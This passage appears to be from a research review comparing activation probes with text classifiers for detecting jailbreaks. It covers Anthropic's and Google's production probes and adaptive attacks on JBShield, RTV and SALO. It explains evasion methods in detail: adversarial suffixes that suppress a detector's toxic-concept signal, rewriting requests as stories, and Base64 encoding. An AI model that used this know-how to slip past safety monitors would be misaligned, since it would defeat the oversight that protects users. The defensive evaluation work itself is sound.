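Disguising an answer can also make it worse. On difficult science questions, two attacks of this type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Refusal-suppression rules don't require the model to encode anything, so they may reduce the quality of its answers less. They also leave the answers in plain language, which should make them easier for a content classifier to recognise.

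*JailbreaksOverTime* evaluated a detector that classifies prompts partly by the model's replies. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that led to harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. Such a detector may suit an operator who wants to stop harmful answers, but finding persistent attackers also requires catching failed attempts.

Neither text nor activations give better accuracy in every test. Latent Guard caught many persuasive rewrites that Llama Guard 3 missed, but it did worse on real conversations. The practical differences are clearer:

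- **Cost.** An activation detector adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.
- **Delay.** A detector that reads the prompt can act before the reply begins, whether it uses text or activations. A classifier that reads the reply has to wait for some of it, and may let a harmful passage through before it stops the rest.
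- **Access.** Anyone who can see a conversation can run a text classifier on it. Activation detectors need the model's internals, which restricts them to the provider or to people running an open-weight model themselves. They also need new training or calibration for each model, because activations from different models aren't interchangeable.

### Probes in production systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published results in 2026 on probes designed for production. These probes are meant to detect harmful content in particular fields rather than a shift in refusal.

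Anthropic's probe monitors conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer as the model writes and gives each token a score. Training it is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag, and then weight each averaged score zₜ by

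wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / sum of exp(zₛ/τ) over all tokens s

With τ set to 1, if an exchange had only two scores, −2 and 3, the higher one would receive over 99% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the passages that look most harmful, and the probe doesn't have to score a harmless opening as harmful.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe almost matched a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more legitimate science questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than the errors of two text classifiers did with each other, which suggests that activations contain information the text classifier misses. The researchers chose the best weights for the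 combination on the test data, which could inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The production system screens every exchange with the probe and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. Anthropic ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without changing what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

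| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe greatly reduced the computation needed, but it did not reduce the number of flags. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025, but both text-only systems in the middle rows flagged less than 0.05%. The low vulnerability rate is uncertain because it rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The flag rate includes any real attacks, so it isn't a false positive rate, and live traffic doesn't show how many attacks the system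 missed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which serves the same purpose as SALO's max pooling. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text classifier and with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

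| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

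The selected probe came close to the language model's overall accuracy at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Referring the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error below that of either method alone, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini. Their results may understate how well the averaging probe performs, because they found on other datasets that their training setup suited larger probes better than linear ones.

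The false positive rate depended heavily on the kind of prompt. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and it flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often. The 2.4% in the jailbreak row is for publicly known methods pooled together, so it is not a miss rate for refusal suppression.

These studies show that probes can work on large commercial models with little extra compute, but not that a provider could run a detector based on the refusal direction with as few false alarms. Harm in the request or reply is probably a better target, because a harmless request remains harmless when the user adds rules about wording. Testing whether a probe's score also stays the same would still require all four groups.

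### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates for SALO, RTV and JBShield were measured on attacks designed without those detectors in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works and tries to get a harmful answer without triggering it. The table shows how often attackers with full access to the model and the detector succeeded using adversarial suffixes.

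| Detector | Model | Requests | Maximum search steps | Harmful reply and no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Llama 3 8B | 100 per setting | 600 | 41% to 53% |
| RTV | Llama 3 8B | 100 | 600 | 7% |
| SALO | Qwen 2.5 7B | 70 | 50 | 1.4% |

The JBShield paper reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded in some settings, including on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar reached an average success rate of 46.2% over five settings, counting only requests for which their search produced a suffix, or about 43% over all 500 attempts. JBShield's second defence, which changes the activations to restore refusal, reduced the success rate but let through up to 31% of the attacks. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not stop the attacks either.

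Derya and Sunar attribute the failure to JBShield's rule that both the toxic and jailbreak concepts must be active to raise a flag. Their suffixes always left the jailbreak concept active but pushed the toxic concept below its threshold, which was enough to avoid a flag. Attacks designed only to suppress refusal succeeded at most 6% of the time because JBShield detected nearly all of them, so a test without attacks adapted to the detector can be very misleading.

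They also argue that an attacker has to target refusal and the detector together, but their figures support this only weakly. Their best combined attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, the same number as an attack aimed only at the detector.

Derya and Sunar's strongest attack against RTV succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. It needed an average of 515 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. They attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between suppressing refusal and matching the profile of a harmless prompt.

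That explanation is doubtful because models answer harmless prompts, so lowering a harmful prompt's refusal score should move it towards the harmless range. The supposed conflict depends on the reversed sign in their plots. RTV may instead be hard to evade because one suffix has to bring 15 related numbers into the normal range at once. If so, a longer or better search might succeed more often.

An attacker could also avoid suffixes. RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts that nobody had adapted to evade it. Some of those prompts may not have led to harmful answers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 7%, but it shows that a suffix attack is not the worst case for this detector.

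SALO still detected 84.3% of the adaptive suffixes, down from 98.6% for ordinary ones in the same experiment. The adaptive attack evaded it on 11 of 70 requests, but only one of the 11 led to a harmful reply. Hu and colleagues describe the other ten as "semantic collapse", in which the suffix distorted the request so much that the model could no longer interpret it. A request about manipulating financial markets drew a confused reply about a programming tool. They conclude that an attacker can't remove the signal without also removing the harmful meaning.

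The experiment doesn't establish this. Hu and colleagues weighted the search heavily towards evasion over getting a harmful answer, which could explain why so many requests became meaningless. The search also stopped after 50 steps, while the attacks on RTV used more than 500 on average. One success in 70 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. The successful request was also borderline, since it asked for a review of a product the writer had never used.

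Hu and colleagues designed both SALO and the attack on it, and Derya and Sunar did the same for RTV. Designers know their detector well, but they may stop searching once an attack has failed, and they attack it with the same assumptions they used to build it. JBShield's figure rose from 0% to 46% when other researchers tested it. RTV and SALO need outside testing too, including attacks that place text before the request, where token order no longer protects SALO.

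Derya and Sunar also cite work in which Bailey and colleagues evaded detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to full activations, which contain thousands of numbers. Reading more numbers therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. The attack changed the model's input vectors directly, which a user typing into a chat window can't do. Derya and Sunar leave open whether a similar attack would defeat RTV.

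Attackers of the production systems had less access but more freedom in how they attacked. Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks by talking to the guarded model. After an estimated 1,736 hours, none had found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions from the system with the probe. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such methods for the earlier system, which used two text classifiers, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each cyberattack request as a story, and both the probe and the text classifiers missed many of the results.

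### Encoded requests and larger models

Activation detectors that look for harm, including SALO, may miss a request in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. A model that never decodes the request can't answer it properly, so the dangerous requests are those it decodes only after it starts writing. A detector that reads only the prompt could miss harm that becomes visible in the reply. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such text first or adding a separate text filter.

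RTV's perfect result on Base64 doesn't remove this concern, because RTV may have reacted to the encoding itself. The four-group test applies here too, with the encoding in place of the wording rules.

Encoding also makes the attack harder to detect for text classifiers that read only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into scattered pieces often became detectable once the model had begun to reassemble them, which is one reason for classifiers to read the prompt and reply together. Refusal-suppression rules don't hide the request by themselves, but an attacker could add them to an encoded request.

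Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Hu and colleagues tested SALO on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and say they can't yet predict which layers it should read in models with 70 billion or more. Derya and Sunar tested RTV only on Llama 3 8B and chose three of its 32 layers, so anyone using it on a model with a different number of layers would have to choose again. The Claude and Gemini probes are better evidence about large models, but they learned to recognise dangerous content from many labelled examples. It is still unclear whether refusal-suppression rules shift the refusal direction in models of that size as they do in Vicuna or Qwen.
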